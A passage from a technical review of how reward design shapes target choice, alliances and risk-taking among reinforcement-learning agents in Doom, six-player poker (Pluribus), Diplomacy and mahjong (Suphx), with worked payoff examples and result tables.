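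Agents also waited in the competition, where hiding earned nothing directly. On the new maps in 2016, entries often circled in one place until targets appeared. Wydmuch and colleagues treat this as poor strategy. A player who waits on a large map may meet very few opponents.

### Which victims a kill reward favours

A kill reward should lead a good player to prefer the easiest victim, as the earlier calculations showed, and the penalties in Arnold's training strengthen this preference. Suppose the agent gains 1 for a kill, and loses 0.02 for each shot and 0.01 for each point of health lost. It gains 0.96 from a helpless victim killed with two shots. It gains only 0.4 from an armed rival who takes five shots to kill and inflicts 50 points of damage, even if the agent is certain to win.

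An agent can learn this preference only if it can tell victims apart. The Doom entries could not read a rival's health directly, and the extra signal in Arnold's training showed only whether any enemy was in view. An agent could still have learned to favour rivals who were close, slow or facing away, but "shoot any player you see" is a much simpler rule and would have earned most of the same reward.

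In some programs, the designers set the rule for choosing a target. Glavin and Madden (2014), in *Adaptive Shooting for Bots in First Person Shooter Games Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to aim in deathmatches of Unreal Tournament 2004, but a fixed rule selected the nearest visible player. The agent's reward was the damage it caused, minus 1 for each shot that caused none. It trained for 60,000 lives at each of three opponent skill levels, facing three opponents of the same level in every match.

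| Opponents | Kills per death | Average reward per life | Share of deaths that were self-kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1.87 | 79.8 | 20% |
| Experienced | 1.07 | 47.7 | 12% |
| Adept | 0.67 | 25.1 | 10% |

Glavin and Madden's agent earned about three times as much reward per life against novices as against adepts. In a mixed match, an agent that could choose its targets would probably have had good reason to seek out novices, but theirs never faced that choice.

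Other designers have preferred the opposite rule. *On the Development of Intelligent Agents for MOBA Games* (2017) describes a partly hand-written target selector for a team arena game. The selector takes each enemy's health into account but puts dangerous enemies first, so that the agent survives as long as possible. A survival reward would likely lead to the same choice.

The ViZDoom results allow an indirect check on whether agents that could choose went after weak rivals. If every entry had spread its kills evenly over the rivals in its matches, the last-placed entry on each track would have died about as often as the right-hand column shows:

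| Track | Last-placed entry | Times killed by rivals | Expected with an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, known map | Ivomi | 111 | About 245 |
| 2016, new maps | WallDestroyerXxx | 145 | 100 |
| 2017, known map | AlphaDoom | 251 | 240 |
| 2017, new maps | DoomNet | 199 | 222 |

Only WallDestroyerXxx was killed by rivals much more often than an even spread would predict. Rivals killed Ivomi much less often, probably because it killed itself so quickly. It seems to have played eight matches, which would make its average life less than six seconds, including two seconds of invulnerability. On the 2017 tracks, rivals killed TBoy most often, and it came fourth on the known map and sixth on the new ones. These results show no consistent sign that agents concentrated on the weakest entry. Even a clear excess of kills against the weakest entry would not have proved a preference, since poor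 players are also easier to hit.

WallDestroyerXxx is still the most interesting case, because it killed only two rivals in two hours of play on the new maps. Rivals killed it 145 times, more often than they killed any other entry. IntelAct or Arnold must have made some of those kills, because the remaining entries made only 138 between them. Trained agents therefore killed a rival that posed almost no threat. Each kill earned a point, so these attacks were not needless, but they don't show that the agents recognised the victim as harmless.

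None of these studies reports who killed whom, or whether agents preferred to attack players who were wounded, weak or had just respawned. But Wydmuch and colleagues published recordings of the 2016 matches. Researchers could use these to check which players were in view each time an agent fired, and so tell whether agents preferred weak targets or killed them more often only because they die more easily.

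### Built-in bots and learning opponents

Most of these agents trained against Doom's built-in bots, which are programmed to fight. An agent that never meets a peaceful player has little reason to learn to spare anyone, and it could well treat a harmless stranger like any other opponent. In self-play, however, peaceful or cautious rivals could in principle appear during training.

Some of the 2017 entries learned in stages. Axon's designers trained it on a small set of human games, then on separate skills such as aiming, and then had it fight F1. Marvin learned from recorded human games and then practised against the built-in bots. Wydmuch and colleagues call that second stage self-play, although Marvin did not play against copies of itself.

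Petrenko, Huang and colleagues (*Sample Factory*, 2020) trained much stronger Doom agents with a system that could run more than 100,000 game frames per second on one computer. In their Deathmatch experiment, a population of eight agents trained separately against built-in bots. The reward was the game score, plus bonuses for causing damage and picking up new types of weapon, minus penalties for dying and for switching weapons too often.

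The researchers let the sizes of these rewards change during training. Every five million frames, the system randomly changed some of them by a factor of 1.2 for the less successful agents, and it replaced the worst agents' networks with copies of the best agents' networks. In Deathmatch, the best agents were those with the most kills, so a stronger penalty for dying would tend to last only if it helped agents kill more. The selection gave agents no extra credit for killing difficult victims rather than easy ones.

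The final agents won every match against the bots at the highest difficulty, with an average score of 80.5 against 12.6. In a four-minute match, that is roughly one kill every three seconds. Opponents this far behind posed little danger, but Petrenko and colleagues do not report which bots the agents attacked first or whether they avoided any.

Petrenko and colleagues also built a version of Deathmatch in which several learning agents could play one another, but the self-play experiment they report used one-against-one duels. They chose duels because they considered them more strategic than deathmatches, which they describe as chaotic. They modelled the training setup on earlier work on Quake III Capture the Flag, a team game. In 100 duels, the best self-play agent beat the best agent trained against bots 78 times, lost 3 and drew 19. The agent trained against bots had adapted too closely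 to one type of opponent. An agent with only one rival cannot choose whom to attack, so the experiment does not show what agents would learn from self-play in a free-for-all.

Lample and Chaplot's matches between Arnold and human players have the same limitation, since they also appear to have been duels. Each side's kills equal the other side's deaths, not counting self-kills. Arnold averaged 8.0 kills in five minutes, and the humans averaged 5.5.

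Nair and Karim (2026) still used a scripted opponent in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games*, training a squad of five computer-controlled characters to fight it. In half of the test matches, a language model chose the squad's tactics every five seconds. This raised the squad's win rate from 11% to 24% against an opponent that changed tactics during the match, even though the model chose to surround the opponent 84% of the time, regardless of what the opponent was doing. The squad had only one enemy, so the experiment can't show how agents choose among several.

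### Fighting over supplies

*WILD-SCAV* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduced an open-world shooter modelled partly on battle-royale games. In its Supply Battle mode, agents search a randomly generated landscape for supply boxes. They can also shoot one another, and an agent that dies drops some of what it has collected. Killed agents return, so the mode is not strictly a battle royale.

The aim is to collect supplies, and a kill is useful mainly for what the victim drops. A good player would therefore presumably rob rivals carrying many supplies and leave alone those carrying none, unless they were dangerous or about to reach the next box. Robbery could also save a lot of searching. In a separate cooperative test, the best algorithm's four agents collected an average of only 99 supplies in three minutes, although the map held more than 200. Chen and colleagues suggest that the agents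 tended to stay near their starting points and missed rich areas further away.

The published training results cover only navigation and two cooperative tasks, in which agents gained nothing by fighting, so they do not show that agents learn to rob one another. Chen and colleagues also tried training one agent in a world with ten others that acted at random, but the agent did not even learn to reach its destination.

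They did hold a public competition that included Supply Battle. They report that conventional reinforcement-learning agents could not handle the competition's tasks efficiently, and describe the winning methods as sets of tricks. In Supply Battle, the winning method automatically aimed at the nearest enemy and fired, regardless of how dangerous that enemy was or what it was carrying.

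## Six-player poker and other games where winnings sum to zero

In poker, every chip that one player loses goes to another player at the table. An agent rewarded in chips therefore has a reason to win them from any player, but no reason to make a rival lose chips to someone else. The best-known agent of this kind is Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most widely played form of poker. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes how Pluribus learned and how it was tested.

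### Chips as the only reward

*Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) gives the rules. Each player starts every hand with $10,000. Before the betting starts, one player must put $50 into the pot (the small blind) and the next must put in $100 (the big blind). Everyone receives two private cards, and five shared cards are dealt later, first three and then one at a time. There are four rounds of betting, one before the shared cards and one after each deal of them. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the highest bet so far) or raise. If everyone else folds, the remaining player takes the pot. Otherwise, the best five-card hand wins.

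Each player starts every hand with $10,000, even after losing everything in the previous one. Brown and Sandholm reset the stacks so that they could treat each hand as a separate sample, but this also means that no player can eliminate another. Bankrupting a rival therefore has no effect on the next hand, whereas in a tournament that pays by finishing place, it would move the other players up.

Suppose Ann puts in $300 and folds. The two blinds also fold, while Bob and Carol keep betting until each has put in $2,000. If Carol wins, she gains $2,450, Bob loses $2,000, Ann loses $300 and the blinds lose $150 between them. Ann would also lose $300 if Bob won, so she has no financial reason to prefer either winner. She can profit from Bob's losses only by staying in the hand and winning the pot herself. Under a last-survivor reward, by contrast, bystanders gain whenever a rival dies.

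A relative-score reward would not change these incentives. Pluribus's five rivals together lose exactly what it wins, so its relative score is always 1.2 times its winnings. A player in such a game has no reason to act out of spite, because it can only move a rival's chips, not destroy them.

### Learning from regret

Pluribus learned by counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a form of self-play that starts with random play. Brown and Sandholm used a version that samples hands instead of examining every possible one:

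1. The program selects one player to update and simulates a hand in which all six players use their current strategies.
2. It goes back over that player's decisions and works out how many chips each alternative action would have won. It can do this because it controls every seat and knows how the others would have responded.
3. For each action, it calculates the regret, which is the action's result minus the average result of the current strategy, and adds it to a running total.
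4. It makes actions with higher total regret more probable.

For example, suppose a player faces a bet in the last round and chooses at random between folding, calling and raising. Folding wins no chips. Calling wins 60 on average, and raising wins 90 because the others often fold. The average of the three is 50, so the regrets are −50, 10 and 40. The usual rule ignores negative totals and makes the probabilities proportional to the positive ones, so the player will now call 20% of the time and raise 80%.

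By the next update, the other players have learned to call these raises, and raising loses 40 chips:

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First update: chips won | 0 | 60 | 90 |
| Regret (average result 50) | −50 | 10 | 40 |
| New probability | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Second update: chips won | 0 | 60 | −40 |
| Regret (average result −20) | 20 | 80 | −20 |
| Total regret | −30 | 90 | 20 |
| New probability | 0% | 82% | 18% |

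Early in training, Pluribus also gave each update more weight than the one before, so the first, random hands soon stopped mattering. If the second update in the example counts double, the totals become −10, 170 and 0, and the player always calls.

Nothing in the calculation depends on who loses the chips.

Pluribus's training is reinforcement learning in the broad sense, since the program improves by trial and error and learns only from its reward. Regret also resembles the comparison with average reward that many reinforcement-learning algorithms make. But most of the agents in earlier sections learned from the actions they took, whereas Pluribus also calculated the results of actions it did not take. Brown and Sandholm note this difference from the self-play programs for Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft 2. Pluribus also stored its regrets directly instead of training a neural network.

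To make the game manageable, Brown and Sandholm grouped similar hands and limited the program to between 1 and 14 bet sizes at each decision. Training took eight days on one 64-core server, which they estimate would cost about $144 to rent. They call the result the blueprint strategy.

In two-player poker, the average strategy that counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) produces converges to a Nash equilibrium. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average if neither side has a built-in advantage. With more players, CFR might not reach an equilibrium, and an equilibrium might not help much anyway. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the second problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player picks a point from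 a different equilibrium, they may end up next to each other.

Brown and Sandholm cite a proof that, in any finite game, CFR eliminates actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. With enough training, it should therefore eliminate one kind of needless attack, a bet that loses more chips than folding would against every possible reply. The proof doesn't cover a bet that works against some opponents and fails against others.

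### Searching during a hand

Pluribus mostly follows the blueprint in the first betting round. After that, it searches for a better strategy for its current situation, looking ahead only part of the way to the end of the hand.

Looking ahead is harder in poker than in chess because players hide their cards. Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to illustrate the problem. If a program assumes its opponent will choose each option a third of the time, all three of its own options look equally good, and it may settle on always playing rock. The opponent can then switch to paper and win every time.

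Pluribus therefore assumes that every player still in the hand, including itself, can choose among four strategies for the rest of it. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it: one folds more often, one calls more often and one raises more often. If Pluribus considers a plan that works only against opponents who rarely raise, the search can have those opponents raise more. Pluribus also calculates what it would do with every hand it could be holding, not just the one it has, so that its bets don't reveal how strong its hand is. A search takes between 1 and 33 seconds.

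### Ten thousand hands against professionals

The standard unit for a poker program's average winnings is milli big blinds per game (mbb/game), where a "game" is a single hand and one mbb is a thousandth of the big blind. With a big blind of $100, winning 48 mbb/game means winning an average of $4.80 per hand.

In the first test, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In the second, two professionals, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Facebook AI (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon University, reports that a third professional, Linus Loeliger, also played against five copies after Brown and Sandholm had submitted the final version of their paper.

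| Human players | Copies of Pluribus | Hands | Advantage of Pluribus (mbb/game) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals | 1 | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Elias and Ferguson, separately | 5 | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |
| Elias alone | 5 | 5,000 | 40 | 22 |
| Ferguson alone | 5 | 5,000 | 25 | 20 |
| Loeliger alone | 5 | 5,000 | 5 | 10 |

These figures are corrected for luck. If Pluribus received very good cards, for example, the researchers subtracted an estimate of what those cards were worth. Even so, 10,000 hands is a fairly small sample. In the first test, the range within two standard errors of the result is −2 to 98 mbb/game. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test, which checks only whether Pluribus was profitable, and found a 2.8% chance of a result at least this good if it was really breaking even. There is good evidence that Pluribus beats most professionals, but only weak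 evidence that it beats Loeliger, whom many consider the best player of this format.

### Limping and donk betting

Limping means entering a hand by calling the big blind instead of raising. Pluribus limped early in its training and gradually stopped, which agrees with the usual human advice. The exception is the small blind, who has already paid half the price of a call.

Raising can win the blinds immediately. If a player raises to $250 and everyone folds, the player collects the $150 that two rivals were forced to bet before making any decision. Even if the raiser lost the whole $250 whenever anyone stayed in, the raise would break even as long as everyone folded 62.5% of the time. A money reward should encourage this kind of attack, since it takes chips from players who offer little resistance. Brown and Sandholm's main paper doesn't break down Pluribus's winnings, so it's unclear how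 much came from the blinds.

Donk betting means calling at the end of one round and then opening the next with a bet. According to Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019), most people avoid donk betting because it looks weak and rarely makes strategic sense. Pluribus did it far more often than the professionals. Pluribus limped less as it trained, as one would expect if limping were a mistake, but it was still donk betting when it beat the professionals. Donk betting could still have been a minor error that Pluribus's other strengths outweighed, since nobody tested Pluribus without it.

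### Why Pluribus can't single anyone out

Pluribus reacts to what players do during a hand, so it can treat someone who has just raised differently from someone who has only called. But its strategy is fixed, so it doesn't adapt to an opponent's habits. A professional who folded too often on the first day would face the same strategy on the second. Pluribus also has no information about who its opponents are, so the five copies in the second test couldn't have colluded against the human.

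The human players knew much more. Each kept the same alias throughout the first test, so the others could learn their habits, and Brown and Sandholm did not hide which player was Pluribus. They asked the professionals not to collude, which poker forbids, but each was free to look for weaknesses in the program. Its fairly steady winnings suggest that they found none they could exploit.

In the second test, the researchers replayed each hand with another copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted that copy's result from the human's. If the other five copies had habits that hurt whoever sat there, those habits would also have lowered the sixth copy's result. The professionals' losses therefore reflect how their play differed from Pluribus's, rather than the copies recognising and targeting them.

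A weak player would probably lose more to Pluribus than a strong one, but only because they would make more mistakes. Pluribus can't recognise a weak player and seek out hands against them. The experiments therefore don't show whether agents rewarded with money learn to target weak players. Testing that would require agents that remember their opponents and, ideally, can choose which table to join.

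### Two players against a third

Pluribus also had little opportunity to form alliances in training. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* that poker players often fold until only two remain and that the rules prohibit collusion. In other games where winnings sum to zero, two players can do much better by teaming up against a third.

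Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied whether agents learn to do this. They fixed one player's strategy and looked at the game that remained between the other two, each of whom can cooperate or defect. There are four possible payoffs:

- R goes to each player if both cooperate.
- P goes to each player if both defect.
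- T goes to a player who defects while the partner cooperates.
- S goes to that partner.

The pair faces a social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S, and either T > R or P > S. In the first case, greed tempts a player to betray a cooperative partner. In the second, a player may defect for fear that the partner will. A game contains an alliance dilemma if at least one fixed strategy for the third player puts the other two in a social dilemma.

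Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games. Each player chose one of two actions, and the payoffs added up to 1. This is equivalent to adding up to zero, because subtracting a constant from a player's payoffs doesn't change their incentives. The researchers tried 11 strategies for the fixed player in each game and found an alliance dilemma in 54% of the games. The percentage depends on how they generated the games, but it suggests that these dilemmas aren't rare.

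They then trained pairs of agents with a basic policy-gradient method in two of these games. In Matching, a player whose action differs from the other two gets nothing, and the others split the payoff. In Odd One Out, the player whose action differs takes everything. In both games, all three share equally if they choose the same action. If the third player always makes the same choice, the two learners receive:

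| Choices of the two learners | Matching | Odd One Out |
|---|---|---|
| Both copy the third player | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| One copies and one differs | 1/2 for the copier, 0 for the other | 0 for the copier, 1 for the other |
| Both differ | 1/2 each | 0 each |

In Matching, the two learners learned to copy the third player and got 1/3 each, although they would have got 1/2 each if both had differed from it. Copying is safer. If the other learner differs 90% of the time, differing averages 0.45 and copying averages 0.483. The two are equal only if the other learner is completely reliable. Peace in Kehagias's shooting duel is fragile for the same reason.

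In Odd One Out, differing from the third player earns three times as much as copying, as long as the partner sometimes copies. Both agents therefore learned to differ every time, which left the whole payoff to the third player. If they had each copied the third player three-quarters of the time, they would have averaged 3/8 each. They could have averaged 1/2 each by taking turns to differ, but they would have needed a way to coordinate.

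The third player in Matching is about as passive as a rival can be, because it repeats one action whatever the others do. The agents could have taken its whole share by allying against it, but they didn't learn to do so. Incomplete learning can cause needless attacks, but here it protected a player that better learners would have exploited.

### What contracts change

Hughes and colleagues found the same failure in a longer game called Gifting. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or discard it. When they have all run out of their own chips, whoever holds the most chips wins a payoff of 1, and tied winners share it.

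If all three players discard every chip, they draw and get 1/3 each. This is an equilibrium, because a gift only helps a competitor. Two players who exchange gifts would share the win and get 1/2 each, but either could accept a gift and give nothing back. Agents that learned independently soon stopped giving gifts, and their games ended in three-way draws.

When the researchers replaced one of the three agents with a program that copied another agent's behaviour, the copied agent learned to give the program chips. The two then shared the win, and the third player got nothing. So the agent could learn to cooperate with a partner that already returned gifts, but independent learners did not learn to return gifts themselves.

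The researchers next let agents sign contracts. On each turn, an agent could propose a partner, an action for the partner and an action for itself. If two agents' proposals matched, the game forced both to take the proposed actions. When two agents that could sign contracts played with one that couldn't, the two learned to exchange gifts and share the win, leaving the third with nothing.

The third agent lost because it was the only one that couldn't make a binding promise. It was no more of a threat to the others than they were to each other. The payoffs were the same as in the experiment without contracts, where all three drew. Whether two agents will combine against a third therefore depends on whether they can trust each other's promises, as well as on the reward.

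When all three agents could sign contracts, they competed for partners. In 50 games after training, players who signed more contracts tended to collect more chips. Hughes and colleagues don't report whether the agents preferred particular partners or how the excluded player differed from the other two.

The researchers also tried contracts that an agent could break. An agent that didn't keep its promise within six steps received a penalty of −1. Agents that were still acting at random broke most of their promises, so they would have learned to avoid contracts. To prevent this, the researchers made them offer randomly chosen contracts at least half of the time when they were free to sign. The agents first signed agreements not to give each other chips and later learned to exchange gifts, which again left one player out. They gave fewer gifts than under binding contracts, probably because partners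 sometimes broke their promises.

*Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) describes related work in which agents learned to form teams through explicit negotiation and to divide the gains fairly.

### Diplomacy without messages

Diplomacy is a much larger game of alliances. Seven players each control a European power on a map with 34 supply centres, and a power with more centres can have more armies and fleets. Players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at the same time. A power wins by holding 18 centres.

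All units are equally strong, so an attack on an occupied province usually needs support from a second unit, which can belong to another power. If France and Germany each send one unit to Burgundy, neither gets in. France can get in by supporting its move from Marseille, but Italy can stop it by attacking Marseille, which cuts off the support. Researchers often study the "no-press" version, in which players can't exchange messages and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

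The reward for eliminating a weak power depends on how the game scores a draw. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes two common systems, in which survivors either share the points equally or divide them in proportion to their supply centres. Anthony and colleagues evaluated their agents with equal shares. The winner got 1, and if nobody had won after about 80 years of game time, each of the n survivors got 1/n. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) uses a third system, sum of squares, in which a power's share is the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of those squares for all powers.

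Suppose that four powers remain, with 14, 11, 8 and 1 centres. The power with 8 would receive these shares if the game ended in a draw:

| What happens first | Equal shares | Shares by centres | Shares by squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.0% | 23.5% | 16.8% |
| It takes the weakest power's last centre | 33.3% | 26.5% | 20.4% |
| It takes one centre from the strongest power | 25.0% | 26.5% | 21.8% |
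| The strongest power takes the weakest's last centre | 33.3% | 23.5% | 15.6% |

With equal shares, the power should try to eliminate its weakest rival, and it benefits just as much if another power does so. With shares by centres, it gains the same from taking a centre from any rival, and it gains nothing when another power eliminates someone, much as in poker. With shares by squares, it does best by attacking the leader, and it loses if the leader absorbs the weakest power. These figures leave out the chance of an outright win, which gives every power a reason to stop the leader. Paquette and colleagues note that human players often work together to stop the leader.

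### How the Diplomacy agents treated one another

Paquette and colleagues trained a network called DipNet to imitate moves from more than 150,000 human Diplomacy games, then trained a copy of it further by self-play. The self-play reward was the average of two scores. The first gave 1 point for each supply centre gained and −1 for each one lost, and the second gave 34 points for an outright win or, in a draw, a share of those points based on centres held. Eliminating a power earned no bonus, and a weak power's centre was worth as much as a strong one's.

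They measured cooperation by counting how often a unit supported another power's unit, and how often that support made the difference between success and failure:

| Players | Share of support orders that helped another power | Share of those that made a difference |
|---|---|---|
| People, without messages | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| People, with private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% |
| DipNet, imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% |
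| DipNet, after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |

After self-play, the agents offered help to other powers more often, but that help was useful only about half as often as before. Multiplying the two columns shows that useful help fell from 0.75% of all support orders to 0.48%. This fits the results from Gifting, where independent learners also failed to develop cooperation, although the Diplomacy agents started with some cooperation learned from human games.

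Neither Paquette and colleagues nor the main text of Anthony and colleagues' paper reports how self-play agents treated weak powers. The closest evidence comes from games in which one agent faced six copies of another. A lone imitation agent among six self-play agents lost all its territory in 52% of games, while a lone self-play agent among six imitation agents did so in 40%. The imitation agent may have been an easy target for the six self-play agents, or it may have been poorly prepared for their style of play. The results don't show which powers eliminated it or how strong it was when they attacked.

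Anthony and colleagues also started from imitation of human games and trained stronger agents. For each position, their method sampled possible sets of orders, tried each against the same sample of opponents' orders and chose the set with the best predicted outcome. They then trained the network to imitate those choices. Their strongest agent learned to respond to a mixture of its own earlier versions.

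Under Anthony and colleagues' scoring, seven equal players would average 14.3% each. One of the strongest agents averaged 19.4% against six copies of the original imitation agent, while a single imitation agent averaged 0.8% against six copies of the stronger agent. Anthony and colleagues don't say whether the six trained agents combined against the imitation agent or defeated it one at a time. A researcher could find out by giving one power a single centre and orders only to hold its position, then recording which powers attacked it under each scoring system.

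Later work suggests that how agents play Diplomacy depends on where training starts as well as on the reward. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Paquette and colleagues' self-play agent did better among other self-play agents but worse among agents that imitated people. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* found that agents played better against human-like opponents if training stopped early, or if a fixed network trained on human games proposed the moves to consider. The 2022 paper also describes a method that penalises an agent for departing too far from human play. Agents using this method were much stronger than agents that only imitated people, and they predicted human moves at least as well.

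More recent projects use language models. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes one to play Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software for testing any language model in the version with messages. For each of its units, a model receives a list of the nearest enemy units and the supply centres it could capture. It also receives its relationship with every other power, on a scale from enemy to ally, and every power's orders from earlier turns. Researchers could use these records to count how often a model attacks a power that it rates as neutral or friendly. However, the scoring system would not necessarily be the cause of such attacks, because a model can play without any training on Diplomacy.

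## Mahjong, racing and the reward for finishing place

Mahjong players take points from one another, but in ranked play only the final order counts, so a player can gain by giving points away. *Suphx* (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, 2020) describes a program trained to play four-player Japanese mahjong with a reward based on its finishing place. The 2022 Neural MMO competition also rewarded teams by finishing place, but added a bonus for kills.

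### The price of coming last

Each player starts a game with 25,000 points, and a game usually lasts 8 to 12 rounds. In each round, players hold 13 hidden tiles and take turns drawing a tile and discarding one. The first to complete a 14-tile hand, normally four sets and a pair, wins the round. All three rivals lose points to the winner if the winner drew the final tile, but if a rival discarded it, only that rival does. Discarding the winning tile is called dealing in. The safest tile to discard is often one the player needs, so avoiding dealing in often means giving up progress towards a winning hand.

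Suphx played on Tenhou, an online platform with more than 350,000 active users, which ranks its better players from 1 to 10 dan. Coming last costs a player of d dan 15(d + 2) ranking points, or 120 points at 6 dan and 180 at 10 dan. Coming third earns and costs nothing. Tenhou also calculates a stable rank, the level at which a player's gains and losses would cancel out. If n₁, n₂ and n₄ are the numbers of first, second and fourth places, then

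stable rank = (5n₁ + 2n₂)/n₄ − 2.

This formula implies 75 points for first place and 30 for second, but Li and colleagues' table of ranking points lists 50 and 20. The calculations below use the formula's values.

For a 10-dan player, moving from fourth place to third is worth 180 points, four times the 45 points for moving from second to first. Moving from third to second is worth 30 points.

### A reward for each round

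The result of a whole game says little about which rounds the agent played well. Round scores can mislead too, since a leader may be right to lose a round cheaply. Li and colleagues therefore trained a separate network, the reward predictor Φ, on games between top human players. After each round, it takes the scores so far and a few other facts, such as who the dealer is, and predicts the final reward. The agent's reward for round k is the change in that prediction:

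rₖ = Φ(rounds 1 to k) − Φ(rounds 1 to k − 1)

Suppose the predictor initially predicts that the leading agent will earn 40 ranking points. The agent then loses 1,000 points to the player in last place, but the game is now so close to its end that the prediction rises to 60. Although the agent lost the round, it receives a reward of 20, the increase in the prediction.

Over a whole game, the differences between successive predictions sum to the last prediction minus the first, because the intermediate ones cancel. Ng, Harada and Russell studied shaping rewards of the same form, which are added to the game's reward, but Suphx's designers used the differences in place of that reward.

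Suphx first learned to imitate top human players and then improved its choice of discards through self-play. It uses a handwritten rule, not a learned one, to decide whether to declare a win. It declares every available win, except in the last round if it would still finish last.

That rule limits what we can learn from Suphx about choosing victims. Suppose Suphx is second in the last round, 3,000 points behind the leader, with a hand worth 2,000. Winning from the leader's discard would close the gap by 4,000 and put Suphx first. Winning from the last-placed player's discard would close it by only 2,000 and end the game with Suphx still second. A good player might pass up the last-placed player's tile and wait for the leader's, but Suphx would take the win because its designers' rule requires it.

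### Fewer last places

The table compares Suphx with two earlier programs, neither of which used reinforcement learning, and with people who had reached 10 dan. Li and colleagues combined the human players' results because each had played few games in the same room after reaching 10 dan.

| | Games | Stable rank | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Rounds won | Rounds dealt in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
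| Bakuuchi | 30,516 | 6.59 | 28.0% | 26.2% | 23.2% | 22.4% | 23.07% | 12.16% |
| NAGA | 9,649 | 6.64 | 25.6% | 27.2% | 25.9% | 21.1% | 22.69% | 11.42% |
| Top human players | 8,031 | 7.46 | 28.0% | 26.8% | 24.7% | 20.5% | Not given | Not given |
| Suphx | 5,760 | 8.74 | 29.3% | 27.5% | 24.4% | 18.7% | 22.83% | 10.06% |

Suphx won slightly fewer rounds than Bakuuchi, but it dealt in less often and finished last less often. Its average place was only about 0.05 better than the top human players'. If those players had turned enough of their last places into third places to match Suphx's 18.7% share of last places, their stable rank would have risen to about 8.35, roughly two-thirds of the way to Suphx's. So most of Suphx's advantage over the top humans came from avoiding last place, as one would expect when the reward penalizes it so heavily.

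Li and colleagues also compared two versions of the agent, one trained on round scores, which work like a money reward, and the other on the predictor's rewards. Each trained for 1.5 million games. Against three weaker agents, the second version reached a higher stable rank. This is partly due to the measure, since stable rank depends on finishing places and only the second version was trained for them.

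For example, in the last round of one game, the agent had a big lead and a good hand. Winning the round would have gained it almost nothing, but discarding a tile that completed an opponent's hand could have lost it first place. The version trained on round scores discarded a risky tile to keep its chance of winning the round, while the version trained with the predictor discarded a safe tile, one that another player had just thrown away, and kept first place.

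In a second, contrasting example, the agent was last and needed more than 12,000 points in the final round to escape last place. One discard would have led to an easy win worth too few points, so the agent chose another that made a win less likely but valuable enough, and it succeeded. It found this discard with a method that Li and colleagues tested separately and didn't use on Tenhou. At the start of a round, the program simulates 100,000 ways the round could go, given its own hand, and adjusts its policy to the results.

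Li and colleagues picked these two positions as illustrations and do not report how often Suphx plays this way.

### Losing on purpose to a harmless rival

Li and colleagues also note that a leader near the end of a game may deliberately let the third- or fourth-placed player win a round. *Building a 3-Player Mahjong AI using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao and Holden, 2022) describes the same tactic in three-player mahjong, where an expert may lose a small amount to the lowest-placed player to secure first place.

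Suppose four players start the last round with the totals below, and A discards a tile that gives D a win worth 2,000 points.

| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38,000 (first) | 36,000 (first) |
| B | 35,000 (second) | 35,000 (second) |
| C | 14,000 (third) | 14,000 (fourth) |
| D | 13,000 (fourth) | 15,000 (third) |

D is 25,000 points behind A and poses almost no threat, but B is only 3,000 behind. If B has a 30% chance of overtaking A in this round, and A otherwise stays first, A can expect 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 30 = 61.5 ranking points by playing on. If A deals in to D instead, A loses 2,000 points but the game ends with A still first, which secures all 75 ranking points. Under a money reward, A would only have lost the 2,000 points.

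But A can't see D's hand, and losing more than 3,000 points would drop A to second. A would also drop to second if B overtook, so dealing in is worthwhile only if there is less than a 30% chance that D's hand is worth more than 3,000 points.

D benefits from accepting, since the win lifts it out of last place. B loses the chance of coming first, and C falls to last, losing 180 ranking points at 10 dan. C was as harmless to A as D was, and A could have dealt in to C instead for the same reward, leaving D last. A placement reward can therefore encourage an agent to help one harmless rival in a way that badly hurts another.

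Neither paper reports a trained agent losing on purpose. Suphx's reward would allow it to learn the tactic, but Li and colleagues did not count how often it dealt in while leading, or to whom. Researchers could check its game records to see whether a narrow lead in the last round made Suphx more likely to deal in to low-placed players whose hands were worth few points.

Zhao and Holden's agent, Meowjong, could not have learned the tactic because it trained on single rounds, and they leave full games to future work. Meowjong seems to have become more aggressive in self-play. Against two opponents that acted at random, it finished first in 72% of rounds and last in 3%. The version that only imitated people finished first in 22% and last in 0.05%. But against two copies of that imitation version, Meowjong came last in only 8% of rounds, compared with 18% when three copies of the imitation version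 played one another. Players of the three-player game also tend to be more aggressive, so the contrast with Suphx's careful style may not come from the reward.

### Mahjong programs since 2025

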